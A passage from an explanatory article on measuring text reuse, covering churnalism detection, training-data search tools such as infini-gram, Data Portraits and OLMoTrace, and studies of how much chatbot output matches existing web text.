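A score of zero can therefore mean either that a text is original or that its source is missing from the corpus.

### The releases nobody pasted in

Churnalism.com held far fewer press releases than articles. According to *New site aims to expose practice of 'churnalism'*, a program collected releases from organisations that issue many, such as big retailers, the government and some police forces. Readers had to paste in the rest. Moore counted hundreds saved in the first two weeks, and readers pointed the Trust to EurekAlert and AlphaGalileo, two websites that collect research announcements. People presumably pasted in a release when they already suspected copying. If so, the collection was better for confirming a suspicion than for estimating how much of the news came from press offices.

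The article collection also had gaps, because it covered only the national press, the BBC and Sky News. In 2010 the hotel chain Travelodge announced that July was the grumpiest month, and Moore found the story in the *Independent*, the *Hartlepool Mail*, the *Yorkshire Post* and the *Tipperary Star*, among others. A reader who pasted in Travelodge's release might find the *Independent*'s article, but the local papers' versions were not in the corpus. Moore also noted that press officers now preferred to go through news agencies. If an agency rewrites a release, a newspaper's article may closely match the agency's copy but share little text with the release.

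For Churnalism US, the Sunlight Foundation also collected releases from EurekAlert and prominent philanthropic foundations. Plagiarism Today still thought the site had a limited number of sources and expected it to miss many examples of copying. Academic collections can be just as selective. The 24,675 releases that Nicholls (2019) gathered all came from leading press release agencies.

### Training data, a stand-in, or a list of works

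The best corpus for testing a language model is its own training data, and a few developers publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data for its OLMo models. The Pythia models, another open family, were trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. With such a model, a match proves that the passage was in the training data, though not that the model learned it from there. A non-match rules out an identical copy anywhere in that data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) relied on this to build a test set of more than 150,000 words in sentence context, keeping only sentences that did not appear in the training data of any model tested.

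Many developers keep their training data secret, so researchers search a stand-in (a proxy corpus), usually a sample of the web. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) searched both actual training data and a proxy to find out whether language models had already seen the passages that psychologists use in reading experiments. For Pythia, they searched the part of the Pile that the models were trained on. For OpenAI's GPT-2, they searched OpenWebText, about eight million documents collected in an open attempt to recreate GPT-2's undisclosed training data. In four of the five sets of passages, the longest matches were short compared with the passages. Pythia's training data therefore contained no complete, identical copies of the passages in those four sets. The same can't be concluded for GPT-2 because, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge,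 its real training data may differ from OpenWebText.

The choice of stand-in can matter a great deal. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut 1,000 texts from SQuAD, a reading test for language models, into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculated what share of each text's strings appeared in various web corpora. They classed a text as "clean" below 20 per cent, also churnalism.com's threshold, and as "dirty" from 80 per cent. Two of the corpora were snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web. The share of dirty texts was 2.7 per cent against the January 2025 snapshot and 33 per cent against February's, even though February's was slightly smaller. A search of January's alone would have suggested that SQuAD was barely on the web.

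A narrower test checks only a list of protected works, such as a publisher's catalogue, which is small enough for software like SuperFastMatch to search. If an answer repeats a long passage from a listed novel, and the passage was not in the prompt, the model has almost certainly memorised it, though possibly from a pirated copy, a review or a page of quotations. An answer copied whole from an unlisted blog scores zero.

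| Reference corpus | What a match shows | What a non-match shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training data | The training data contained the passage | The training data contained no identical copy |
| A sample of the web | The passage exists elsewhere, and the model may have trained on it | The sample has no identical copy, but the training data may have one |
| A list of protected works | The answer repeats a listed work, whichever copy the model learned from | The answer does not repeat the listed works, but it may repeat others |

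### Sorting every suffix

SuperFastMatch kept its index in memory, which is impractical for trillions of tokens. Researchers who search training data often keep the index on disk instead, in a structure called a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. Every run of characters in a text is the start of a suffix, so sorting the suffixes alphabetically brings all copies of a run together.

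*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the string "aabaca". The table lists its six suffixes in alphabetical order, with positions counted from zero. The last column matters only for a compressed version of the method, explained below.

| Rank | Starting position | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a | c |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca | none |
| 3 | 1 | abaca | a |
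| 4 | 3 | aca | b |
| 5 | 2 | baca | a |
| 6 | 4 | ca | a |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. To count the letter "a", a program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with it, at ranks 1 and 4, so the count is four. To find each end of this range, the program looks at the middle entry of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Even a list of 1.4 trillion suffixes needs only about 41 steps for each end.

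The sorted list also gives the longest partial match. The string "abab" does not occur in "aabaca", but it would sort between the suffixes "aabaca" and "abaca", sharing one letter with the first and three with the second. The suffixes that begin most like the query are always next to it in the order, so no other suffix can share more, and the longest match is "aba".

Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, sorts tokens instead of letters. Its index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for a position. The index for RedPajama, an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in about two days. Counting a run takes about 20 milliseconds on average, even if the run is 1,000 tokens long. An ordinary table of all the five-token runs in such a corpus would take up 28 terabytes and could not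 count longer runs. Because the index stores positions, infini-gram can also fetch the documents that contain a match. For a larger corpus, it splits the text into parts, searches them in parallel and adds up the counts.

infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the manual for its public search service, lists the full training data of one of Ai2's OLMo 2 models, at 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It lists nothing for Olmo 3, the next generation.

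Infini-gram mini uses a compressed index called an FM-index, which is common in genetics. It replaces the original text with the letter that comes before each suffix, taking the suffixes in sorted order, as in the last column of the table. To count "ba", the program takes the four suffixes that begin with "a" and looks at the letters before them. One of these letters is "b", so "ba" occurs once. A longer query works the same way, one letter at a time from right to left. The column compresses well, and the index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others when needed.

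The resulting index is 0.44 times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 20 terabytes of storage, which took the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. An index this compact is slower to search. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes less than 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 takes 8 seconds in the January 2025 snapshot and 25 in DCLM-baseline, a larger filtered web corpus. Retrieving 3,000 characters of a document takes up to 4.5 seconds. According to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, the public service now covers all the Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. Together with the older corpora, these total about 83 terabytes of text and 37 terabytes of index.

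### A yes or a no

An index can be much smaller if it only has to show whether a string is in the corpus. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) proposed that developers publish such an index for every training set. They built one for the Pile with a Bloom filter, the same kind of bit array that SuperFastMatch uses to rule out windows quickly. The index takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3 per cent of the size of the text.

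The filter saves space by storing only consecutive, non-overlapping tiles of 50 characters from the corpus. The program checks every 50-character window of a submitted text against the filter and joins matches exactly 50 characters apart into a longer passage. The filter never misses a stored tile, but it wrongly reports about one in a thousand absent strings as present. Lowering that rate to one in ten thousand would increase the filter's size to about 36 gigabytes.

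The filter can still miss copied text that straddles two tiles. Only a passage of at least 99 characters is certain to contain a whole tile. In a copied sentence of 60 characters, a whole tile can start at only 11 positions, so the chance of detecting the sentence is 11 in 50, or 22 per cent. The program also misses the ends of longer passages. A copied passage of 200 characters usually contains three whole tiles, so the program counts 150 characters and understates the output share. The method therefore suits whole documents better than single sentences.

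In a small test, Marone and Van Durme mixed text from the Pile with paragraphs from *New York Times* articles of August 2023, which were published three years too late to be included in it. They classed a text as part of the Pile if its longest match covered more than 90 per cent of the text. The filter and a conventional search engine both classified every text correctly, but the filter took 0.015 seconds per text and the search engine took 11. A few short strings from the new articles were already in the Pile, including the 50 characters of "National Counterintelligence and Security Center,", but none of them joined up into a longer passage.

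*StarCoder* (2023) describes two tools that come with the code-writing model StarCoder. A programmer can check the model's suggestions against a 26-gigabyte Bloom filter of its training code, then use a full search index to investigate a match, since the filter cannot count copies or show where a match came from.

The training text is also hard to recover from the filter, which stores only hashes. Someone trying to rebuild a document would have to guess the next 50 characters at once. Marone and Van Durme suggest that a company with secret training data could in principle publish such a filter. Outsiders could then test whether a passage was in the data, although they would have to trust the company to have included everything.

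### OLMoTrace

Ai2 built OLMoTrace to show users of its public chatbot where the model's wording also appears in the training data. The tool uses infini-gram and an index of the model's complete training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). At seven bytes per token, an index of 4.6 trillion tokens takes up about 32 terabytes.

For each token in an answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run starting there that appears in the training data, using the neighbouring-suffix method that found "aba" above. It discards any run contained in a longer one. A run may not begin or end in the middle of a word or continue past a full stop, so a copied paragraph is matched as separate sentences.

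It then multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run, which gives long runs of rare words the lowest values. It keeps the runs with the lowest values, at most one for every 20 tokens in the answer. For each run, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary fits the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and documents took 4.5 seconds per answer.

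For an answer of that length, OLMoTrace keeps at most 23 runs, then merges any that overlap. It discards most matches by design, so the highlighted part of an answer can't serve as its output share. The highlights are still useful for tracing text to the training data. In one example, the model solved a competition math problem, and a line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of its training. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence that it is true.

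| Tool | Text searched | Index size | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens (RedPajama) | about 10 TB | about 20 milliseconds per count | a count and the documents |
| infini-gram mini | 46 TB | 20 TB | 0.4 to 25 seconds per count | a count and the documents |
| Data Portraits | 0.89 TB (the Pile) | 0.027 TB | 15 milliseconds per short text | yes or no for each 50-character string |
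| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens (OLMo 2) | about 32 TB | 4.5 seconds per answer | selected passages, with up to ten documents each |

### How much of a song is in the corpus

These tools can also measure how much of a known work a corpus contains. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, August 2026) did this for 4,616 American hit songs and 50 books. The paper is about unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it no longer reproduces something. A songwriter may ask for a song to be forgotten, but the unlearning software needs a list of specific passages, so someone has to find where the song appears in the training data.

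They call the share of a work that appears in a corpus its coverage. For a work w of m words, a corpus C and a minimum match length of N words:

coverage(w, C, N) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m

Here cⱼ is 1 if word j lies inside a run of at least N words that also appears in C, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is thus a source share that uses the whole corpus in place of the model's output.

A work can have full coverage even if no page contains all of it. Suppose one web page quotes "The council will close the town library" from the twelve-word press release and another quotes "on Friday for urgent repairs". If a match must be at least five words long, both quotations count and coverage is 100 per cent. If it must be at least seven, only the longer quotation counts and coverage falls to 58 per cent.

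Jha and colleagues found this kind of scattering in Olmo 3's mid-training data, a mix of text used in a later stage of training. "Never Gonna Give You Up" had coverage of 94.2 per cent when matches had to be at least five words long, and 56.4 per cent when they had to be at least 25. The matches came from at least 147 documents. In the corpora they examined, the lyrics appeared on lyrics sites and in a Python program, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a restaurant review and a page of pick-up lines. Books were more likely to appear as excerpts and commentary than as complete copies.

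Song lyrics can enter a reference corpus soon after release. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and Common Crawl's January 2025 snapshot already covered all of its lyrics, even counting only matches of at least 50 words.

Of the 4,663 works in the count, 98.6 per cent had at least one five-word match in the mid-training data, but a large corpus will contain some five-word runs from almost any English text. Some songs also matched text written before them. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd, for example, had about 20 per cent coverage at seven words in a corpus from before its release, because it quotes a poem from 1910. The 25-word and 50-word figures are much better evidence that the corpus contains a song's own text.

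Models were most likely to reproduce the parts of a work that appeared most often in the corpus, such as choruses and famous refrains. This is only a correlation, and choruses are also repetitive, which can make them easier to predict. Two models could continue parts of another Weeknd song, "Drive", although it was newer than both models. Those parts were so repetitive that the continuation was nearly obvious from the prompt.

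Jha and colleagues used infini-gram mini to find passages that overlapped with 50 chosen works, then tried to make language models unlearn those works. Both unlearning methods tested also reduced how much the models could reproduce of the works they were supposed to keep. The researchers counted the 100-character passages that a model had at least a one in a thousand chance of reproducing exactly when given the preceding 100 characters. The first method, applied to six models, reduced this count by an average of 22 per cent in the works to be forgotten and 26 per cent in the works to be kept. The second, tested on three of those models, reduced it by 85 and 79 per cent respectively.

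### How preparing the text changes the matches

Developers usually remove duplicate pages before training. Marone and Van Durme note that the developers of GPT-3 and other models did this with a technique by Broder. If the developer keeps one of fifty copies of a passage, the output share of an answer that repeats it stays the same, but the count drops from fifty to one. Removing near-duplicates can also lower the score, because the remaining copy may differ by a word from the one the answer matches.

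Other steps raise or lower the counts. The Pile deliberately repeats some of its parts, which expands it from 825 to 1,254 gibibytes. Liu and colleagues removed every document from their copy of the Pile in which at least 80 per cent of the 13-word runs also appeared in the test data. This removed 0.6 per cent of the documents, and a search of the remaining text cannot find anything that appeared only in the removed ones. A corpus may therefore differ slightly from a model's training data even if both have the same name.

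Tokenisation affects where a match can begin and end. In infini-gram, a search for "a" counts the word "a" but not every letter "a", because the engine matches only whole tokens. Models also divide text differently, so a minimum of ten tokens can cover different amounts of text for two models. Michaelov and colleagues avoided this by counting in words. Infini-gram mini searches the raw characters, so a query can start or stop anywhere.

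It does distinguish capitals from small letters. In the council example, the release begins with "The council" and the article has "the council", so a case-sensitive search finds eight shared words instead of nine. Differences in spacing and punctuation also shorten matches, particularly in song lyrics, which one site may print with line breaks and another with slashes. Extracting text from a web page can also leave a caption or a menu in the middle of a paragraph, which splits one long match into two.

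A reference corpus may also contain text that the model itself wrote. If someone posts a chatbot's answer online and Common Crawl collects the page, the answer will match that page in full, even though the chatbot wrote it first. Using a corpus from before the model's release avoids this, but an older corpus also lacks the newest pages in the training data. The training data itself may contain text by other models. The Olmo 3 mid-training mix, for example, includes worked reasoning generated by Google's Gemini and several other models. A match with that reasoning is still a match with the training data, but the matched document is another model's output, which may itself repeat a source outside the corpus.

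## How much of a model's ordinary output matches existing text

OpenAI answered the *New York Times* that ordinary users don't paste in the opening of an article. Those users may still receive existing text when they ask for a recommendation letter or an explanation of black holes. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much. They sent chatbots harmless requests and calculated the share of each answer's characters that lay in runs of at least 50 characters also found on the web. This measure is very similar to the churn score.

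### Fifteen writing tasks

The 3,696 prompts covered 15 tasks, five each in creative, expository and argumentative writing. Two Reddit forums supplied a thousand prompts each, one with ideas for short stories and the other with questions people wanted explained simply. Requests for reviews of well-known films and books made up another 1,476. The remaining eleven tasks had 20 prompts each, mostly written by the team, such as "Write a travel blog post about Rwanda." The averages give every task equal weight, so the 20 requests for encyclopedia articles count as much as the thousand story ideas.

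Aerni and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024: three of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, three of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5. The models' training data is undisclosed, so the team instead searched 10 terabytes of public web text from before the end of March 2022. Because the models had also learned from newer pages and private sources, the team treats its figures as a lower bound on the overlap with the real training data.

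An answer may also repeat words from the prompt. A chatbot asked for an essay about a famous quotation will probably quote it, and the quotation will be on the web. The team therefore calculated an adjusted length for each match by subtracting the length of the longest string it shared with the prompt. A 70-character match that shares a 30-character string with the prompt has an adjusted length of 40 and does not count. A 90-character match that shares the same string has an adjusted length of 60, so it counts, and all 90 characters go into the score. The team also discarded refusals and answers of fewer than 20 characters.

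### From 7 to 15 per cent

The average share of output that matched existing text ranged from about 7 per cent for Gemini to just over 15 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. All the Claude and Llama models averaged more than 10 per cent. In a 2,000-character answer, that range is 140 to 300 characters, enough for two to six runs of the minimum length. The results barely changed when the software always chose the most likely next token.

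The task affected overlap more than the model did. Expository writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, depending on the model, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27 per cent. Half of the stories written from Reddit prompts contained no match, but half of the travel blog posts, also classed as creative, had more than 5 per cent overlap. A single percentage for a model therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests, and a company could lower its figure by testing mostly fiction.

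Aerni and colleagues checked their mix of prompts against real use by scoring 58,164 replies from WildChat and 14,675 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of chatbot conversations. They used only the first exchange of each conversation, and only if it was in English and the reply had at least 500 characters. The overlap rates were similar to those in the main experiment. The chatbots in these collections were older (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2), so the check is better evidence for the choice of prompts than for any one model's score.

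Long matches were much rarer than short ones. Almost every answer contained a match of 30 characters, but only about 2.5 per cent of answers contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. In two of the longest matches, Claude 3 Haiku produced 1,024 characters of existing code in a tutorial on setting up a web server, and Claude 3 Opus produced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. A few answers consisted almost entirely of existing text, often with passages from several sources.

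Six of the nine longest matches that the team examined contained code, although none of the prompts explicitly asked for a program. Some of this code was boilerplate that programmers everywhere write the same way, but other matches included variable names and comments that two people would be unlikely to choose independently. News articles also produced long matches, which were word-for-word quotations from interviews. The chatbot sometimes attributed these to the right speaker, sometimes to the wrong one, and sometimes to nobody.

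### People given the same tasks

The team also scored human-written texts for three of the tasks: 1,000 Reddit stories, 1,000 Reddit explanations and 4,388 IMDb film reviews. All were posted in May 2024 or later, so none could match itself in the corpus. The median output share was zero in all three groups, meaning that at least half the texts in each contained no 50-character match. The models' medians were as high as 7.5 per cent. Only the GPT models had a median of zero, and only in story writing.

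The film reviews had a median of zero but an average of more than 7 per cent, as high as some of the models' overall averages. Aerni and colleagues checked the 135 reviews with an output share of at least 80 per cent and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other websites. They attribute the high average to this plagiarism. But if every review counts equally, these 135 reviews, which are 3 per cent of the total, can add at most about three percentage points to the average. The rest must come from reviews with lower shares, through either partial copying or the stock phrases of film criticism.

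The gap between models and people is clearer for stories and explanations, because the models' averages were also higher. Some of the gap may come from typing errors, which break exact matches and are probably more common in forum posts than in a chatbot's answers.

Aerni and colleagues also compared model-written news articles about 20 real events from before the models' training data ended with model-written articles about 20 real events from afterwards. The overlap was nearly twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that the models were drawing on memorised reports as well as the general habits of news writing. But the reference corpus ended in March 2022, before any of the later events. It could not contain the names, dates and quotations specific to them, so even a reporter writing independently would probably have matched it less often for those events.

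### What a 50-character match can be

Fifty characters is about nine words. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a few web pages. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", a phrase anyone might write. Both strings count equally towards the output share.

The team also compared the matches with other 50-character strings from the same answers, using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The matches tended to be more predictable, with a median perplexity of 282 against 370 for the other strings. People's writing showed the same pattern, with medians of 278 and 415. This is consistent with a mixture of stock phrases and rarer memorised text, but it doesn't show the proportions, so a 15 per cent share of matching output doesn't mean that 15 per cent is memorised. Long matches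 are better evidence of memorisation because stock phrases seldom run to several hundred characters.

### Shorter matches and the Creativity Index

Earlier work on the same problem used shorter runs of text. In 2023, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues published RAVEN, a set of tests for how much of a model's text is new compared with its training data. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAVEN showed GPT-2 tended to copy large chunks of its training data and lost coherence where its wording was most novel.

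Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, avoided choosing a single minimum match length. For a text x and a minimum of n words, they calculate its uniqueness, the share of words that lie in no matching run of at least n words. If the matches are exact, this is simply what the output share leaves over:

uniqueness(x, n) = 1 − output share(x, n)

Their Creativity Index adds up the uniqueness over a range of minimum lengths, starting at five words. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the uniqueness over minimum lengths of five to eleven words, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the council library example, the fifteen-word text shares a run of nine words with the press release. The text's uniqueness is 40 per cent for minimum lengths of five to nine words and 100 per cent for ten and eleven, so the average over the seven lengths is 57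 per cent.

Lu and colleagues searched 900 million web documents for exact matches with text from five models, the newest from early 2024, and from professional writers and public speakers. The human texts scored 52 per cent higher than the models' in novels, 31 per cent higher in poems and 115 per cent higher in speeches. The team first removed every document that copied, quoted or cited the human text under test, because otherwise a famous passage, such as one by Hemingway, would have matched copies of itself online and scored zero. The human writers were unusually accomplished, unlike the Reddit users in the other study.

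GPT-4 was trained on newer and private data outside this corpus, which would have inflated its score. Lu and colleagues replaced the web pages with text generated by three other models, and human novels then scored 30 per cent higher than GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4's writing resembles other models' text more than novelists' writing does, but it is weaker evidence of copying, because models can produce similar phrasing without having copied the same page.

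Such scores depend heavily on the minimum length. Chen and colleagues asked models for stories, poems and speeches and counted how many n-grams in the output also appeared in the Pile. The table gives the percentages for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and for Tulu 3 8B, a version of Llama trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Task | 5-grams found in the Pile | 11-grams found in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
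| Llama 3.1 8B | stories | 99.0 per cent | 17.3 per cent |
| Tulu 3 8B | stories | 97.4 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| Tulu 3 8B | poems | 92.4 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| Tulu 3 8B | speeches | 98.4 per cent | 16.8 per cent |

The two percentages in each row describe the same texts. At five, nearly everything matches, and the differences between models almost disappear. In one such match, reported by Liu and colleagues, OLMoTrace linked "I'm going on an adventure", from a Tolkien-style story by one of Ai2's OLMo models, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The phrase has 25 characters, half the minimum that Aerni and colleagues used. The first version of churnalism.com counted runs as short as 15 characters. Against a corpus of this size, that setting would mark almost any English text as copied, whether a person or a model wrote it.

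Findings differ on the effect of later training. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, lowered the Creativity Index by an average of 30 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that the further training that turned Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu 3 8B raised the index in all three tasks and cut the overall 11-gram overlap from 17.3 to 8.7 per cent. The models, training methods and reference corpora all differed, so neither result necessarily applies to chatbots in general.

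A high Creativity Index may also have little to do with creativity. Saakyan and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction written by people and models. To count as creative, an expression had to be original, make sense and fit its context. The writers judged the quarter of expressions with the most novel wording not creative about 91 per cent of the time. For example, GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored as highly novel but was judged not to fit its context. About a quarter of the expressions that the writers called creative had less novel wording than average.

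### Asking for original text

Aerni and colleagues tested whether models copy less when told to write content "completely original and free from any existing text on the Internet". They used eleven of their tasks, leaving out the Reddit prompts and the reviews because of the cost. The average share of output that matched existing text fell from about 16 per cent to about 6 for the Llama models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. An ordinary set of assistant instructions, adapted from Anthropic's own, also lowered the average slightly, although it did not mention originality.

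Even with the specific instruction, the models occasionally repeated 600 or 700 characters of existing text. The instruction mostly removes the shorter matches, so a user who needs original work would still have to check the answer.

Other instructions had less effect. Lu and colleagues gave ChatGPT encouragements such as "be bold and creative" and found no significant change in its Creativity Index. This may be because a request for bold ideas doesn't mention wording. Chen and colleagues told Tulu 3 8B not to repeat its training data, but the 11-gram overlap in its creative writing fell only from 8.7 to 8.4 per cent. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) reports that requests for novelty made the output slightly more original and slightly worse.

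Retraining the model had a larger effect. Chen and colleagues collected passages that the model had memorised, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the original model to prefer the paraphrases. The overlap fell to 5.5 per cent, but the model's success rate in reciting the openings of famous poems and books on request also fell, from 28 to 5.5 per cent. In a variant, they trained the model to follow a switch that allowed or forbade copying. The success rate was still 27.5 per cent when copying was allowed, and the overlap in creative writing was 6.3 per cent when it was forbidden.

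### Later models

The output shares of 7 to 15 per cent are for chatbots from 2024, and current ones may repeat more or less. Newer measurements exist for open models, whose complete training data researchers can search. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested Olmo 3 32B and two smaller models, Comma and its Danish descendant DFM Decoder. All three were base models, which continue a text and have not yet been trained as chatbots.

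The prompts were everyday sentences that volunteers wrote for Tatoeba, an online collection of example sentences. Barmina and colleagues first removed every sentence that occurred in a model's training data. For Olmo 3, this eliminated 826 of 2,000 English sentences, which illustrates how often short, ordinary wording occurs by chance in trillions of tokens. They then looked for matches of at least 50 tokens, which Aerni and colleagues put at 150 to 200 characters.

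Between 0.4 and 0.9 per cent of the outputs contained such a match. The rate was 1.4 to 2.8 per cent when the prompts were unseen sentences that resembled the training data. Generating ten continuations of each everyday sentence raised the chance of a long match, with 3.3 to 7.2 per cent of the sentences leading to at least one. Extraction prompts taken from the openings of training documents produced long matches in 9 to 13.6 per cent of outputs.

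With no prompt, the rate ranged from 1.9 per cent to 41.4 per cent, with Olmo 3 the highest. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 of Olmo 3's matching outputs and classed 72 as coding exercises or code. Comma mostly repeated software licences, code and standard web pages. Generating text without a prompt is very different from ordinary use, such as writing a letter on request.

These rates are shares of outputs, so they can't be compared directly with the averages for the 2024 chatbots, which are shares of the generated text. Barmina and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Milad Nasr and colleagues prompted open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. Between 0.16 and 1.4 per cent of the generated tokens lay in matches of at least 50 tokens. Much of the difference from the chatbots' 7 to 15 per cent probably comes from the earlier experiment's minimum match length,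 which was three or four times as long.

Training a base model to be a chatbot could raise or lower its rate, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their results to chatbots without a test. Mimir, a small model that follows instructions, learned from a curated mixture of tasks, conversations and worked reasoning instead of a general sample of the web. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mimir* that two audits found a negligible share of memorised responses. The model has 1.78 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth of the 405 billion in the largest Llama model in the 2024 study.

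## Telling memorised text from chance, quotation and stock phrases

When a chatbot's answer shares a passage with a web page, the model may have memorised the page, the passage may be a common phrase, or the user may have pasted it into the prompt. The score is the same in all three cases because a matcher only checks whether two texts contain the same run of characters.

| Explanation | Example | What it means for memorisation |
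|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | "in the early hours of the morning" | The model needed no particular page to learn it |
| Name or title | "White House Chief of Staff Reince Priebus" | The model probably learned it from many pages |
| Boilerplate | a copyright notice or a software licence | The model memorised it, but few people would object |
| Quotation | a politician's words in a summary of the news | The model memorised it, and may have credited the speaker |
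| Common source | a news agency story that fifty websites carry | The model memorised it, perhaps from a different page |
| Text in the prompt | an article that the user pasted in or a web search retrieved | The match is no evidence of memorisation |
| Copying in the other direction | a web page that reprints the chatbot's answer | The match is no evidence of memorisation |

Quotation may be a good defence against a charge of plagiarism, but if the quoted words were not in the prompt or a web search result, the model has still memorised them.

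### A month of news, checked by hand

*Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale* (Nicholls, 2019) is the best test so far of what overlap scores mean in journalism. Nicholls took more than 162,000 articles that leading American and British news sites published between 13 April and 12 May 2017, and compared them with one another, with 125,508 stories from four news agencies, and with press releases from the distribution service PR Newswire.

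To work out who had copied whom, Nicholls needed to know which article came first. The times shown on news sites were too unreliable, so Nicholls used the time a crawler first fetched each article, which was within 15 minutes of publication. The first article to contain a run of words counted as the source of those words. This gets the direction of copying right within the collection, but it treats an article as original if the reporter copied it from a local paper outside the collection.

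Nicholls made the comparison with runs of five words and again with runs of seven, and recommended seven. Five-word runs found more reuse but also more coincidental matches. For example, two unrelated articles that both contained "in the first quarter of the year 2017" shared four five-word runs and two seven-word runs. Four-word runs would have produced even more coincidences, since almost any two articles quoting academics from the same university would match on its name. Much longer runs miss copying, because a copyist can defeat a test for ten-word runs by changing one word in every ten.

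Nicholls read 152 random pairs of articles that shared at least one 7-gram, plus another 65 pairs with between 3 and 25 per cent overlap, to find out why they matched. The sample left out press releases, agency stories and pairs from the same news site. In every pair with at least 20 per cent overlap, the articles had reused text. In every pair below 5 per cent, the overlap was a coincidence, stray text from the web page, or a quotation or two on a shared topic. Nicholls reports no such clear result for the pairs in between.

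Real reuse was often innocent. Many of the high-overlap pairs quoted the same social media posts but were otherwise entirely different. For instance, ABC News and the British paper *Metro* both reported a celebrity pregnancy with much the same selection from the couple's Instagram page. Nicholls therefore treated the amount of overlap as an extreme upper limit on improper copying. These findings supported the similar advice the Trust had given readers about high scores on churnalism.com.

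Nicholls drew two rules from the check. The first is to ignore articles in which no more than 5 per cent of the 7-grams match, or perhaps 10 per cent with 5-grams. The second is to ignore any 7-gram that occurs 50 or more times. In a sample of 300 frequent 7-grams, every one that occurred at least 100 times was a name, a stock phrase or boilerplate such as the Associated Press copyright notice, parts of which appeared in more than 17,000 articles. The second rule removes only 0.02 per cent of the different 7-grams, but these have a disproportionate effect on the scores. It also removes a few real quotations, since some of President Trump's tweets appeared up to 70 times.

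The 50-use rule would work badly in a test of a language model because it would discard frequent text such as choruses, which Jha and colleagues found models were most likely to reproduce. A famous chorus and a copyright notice may occur equally often, so a test can't tell them apart by frequency alone.

### Why so few press releases turned up

Only 0.05 per cent of the news text in the study matched the press releases. Nicholls attributed 27.3 per cent to the news agencies and classed 70.1 per cent as original. The news sites used about half of what the agencies sent out, but only 0.25 per cent of the 7-grams in the releases. Some of that may have come through the agencies, since about two-fifths of the release text found on the news sites had also appeared in agency copy.

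These figures are hard to reconcile with the Cardiff finding that 19 per cent of press stories came wholly or mainly from public relations. Nicholls did not conclude that reporters had stopped using press releases, because PR Newswire carries only some of them and press officers increasingly email their text directly to journalists. A Dutch researcher who collected releases from organisations' own websites and staff found that a release had prompted about one in ten of the articles mentioning those organisations.

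Nicholls was more confident in the figure for news agencies because it could be checked against credits. Newspapers usually credit an agency when they print a lot of its copy, and these credits agreed well with the matches. They rarely credit press releases, so no similar check could show how many releases were missing from the collection. The method worked on the text it had, and the very low figure for press releases is probably due more to gaps in the collection than to how rarely journalists copy them.

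### How long a chance match can be

Seven words, or about 40 characters, was a sensible minimum match length for a month of news. A larger corpus needs a longer minimum because it gives each phrase more chances to appear independently. A rough model can be used to estimate how much longer the minimum should be.

Suppose that each character of ordinary text carries h bits of information on average, given the characters before it. A run of n characters then behaves like one choice among 2^(h × n) equally likely strings. In a corpus of N characters, the expected number of chance copies of that run is:

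expected copies = N / 2^(h × n)

This falls to one when:

n = log2(N) / h

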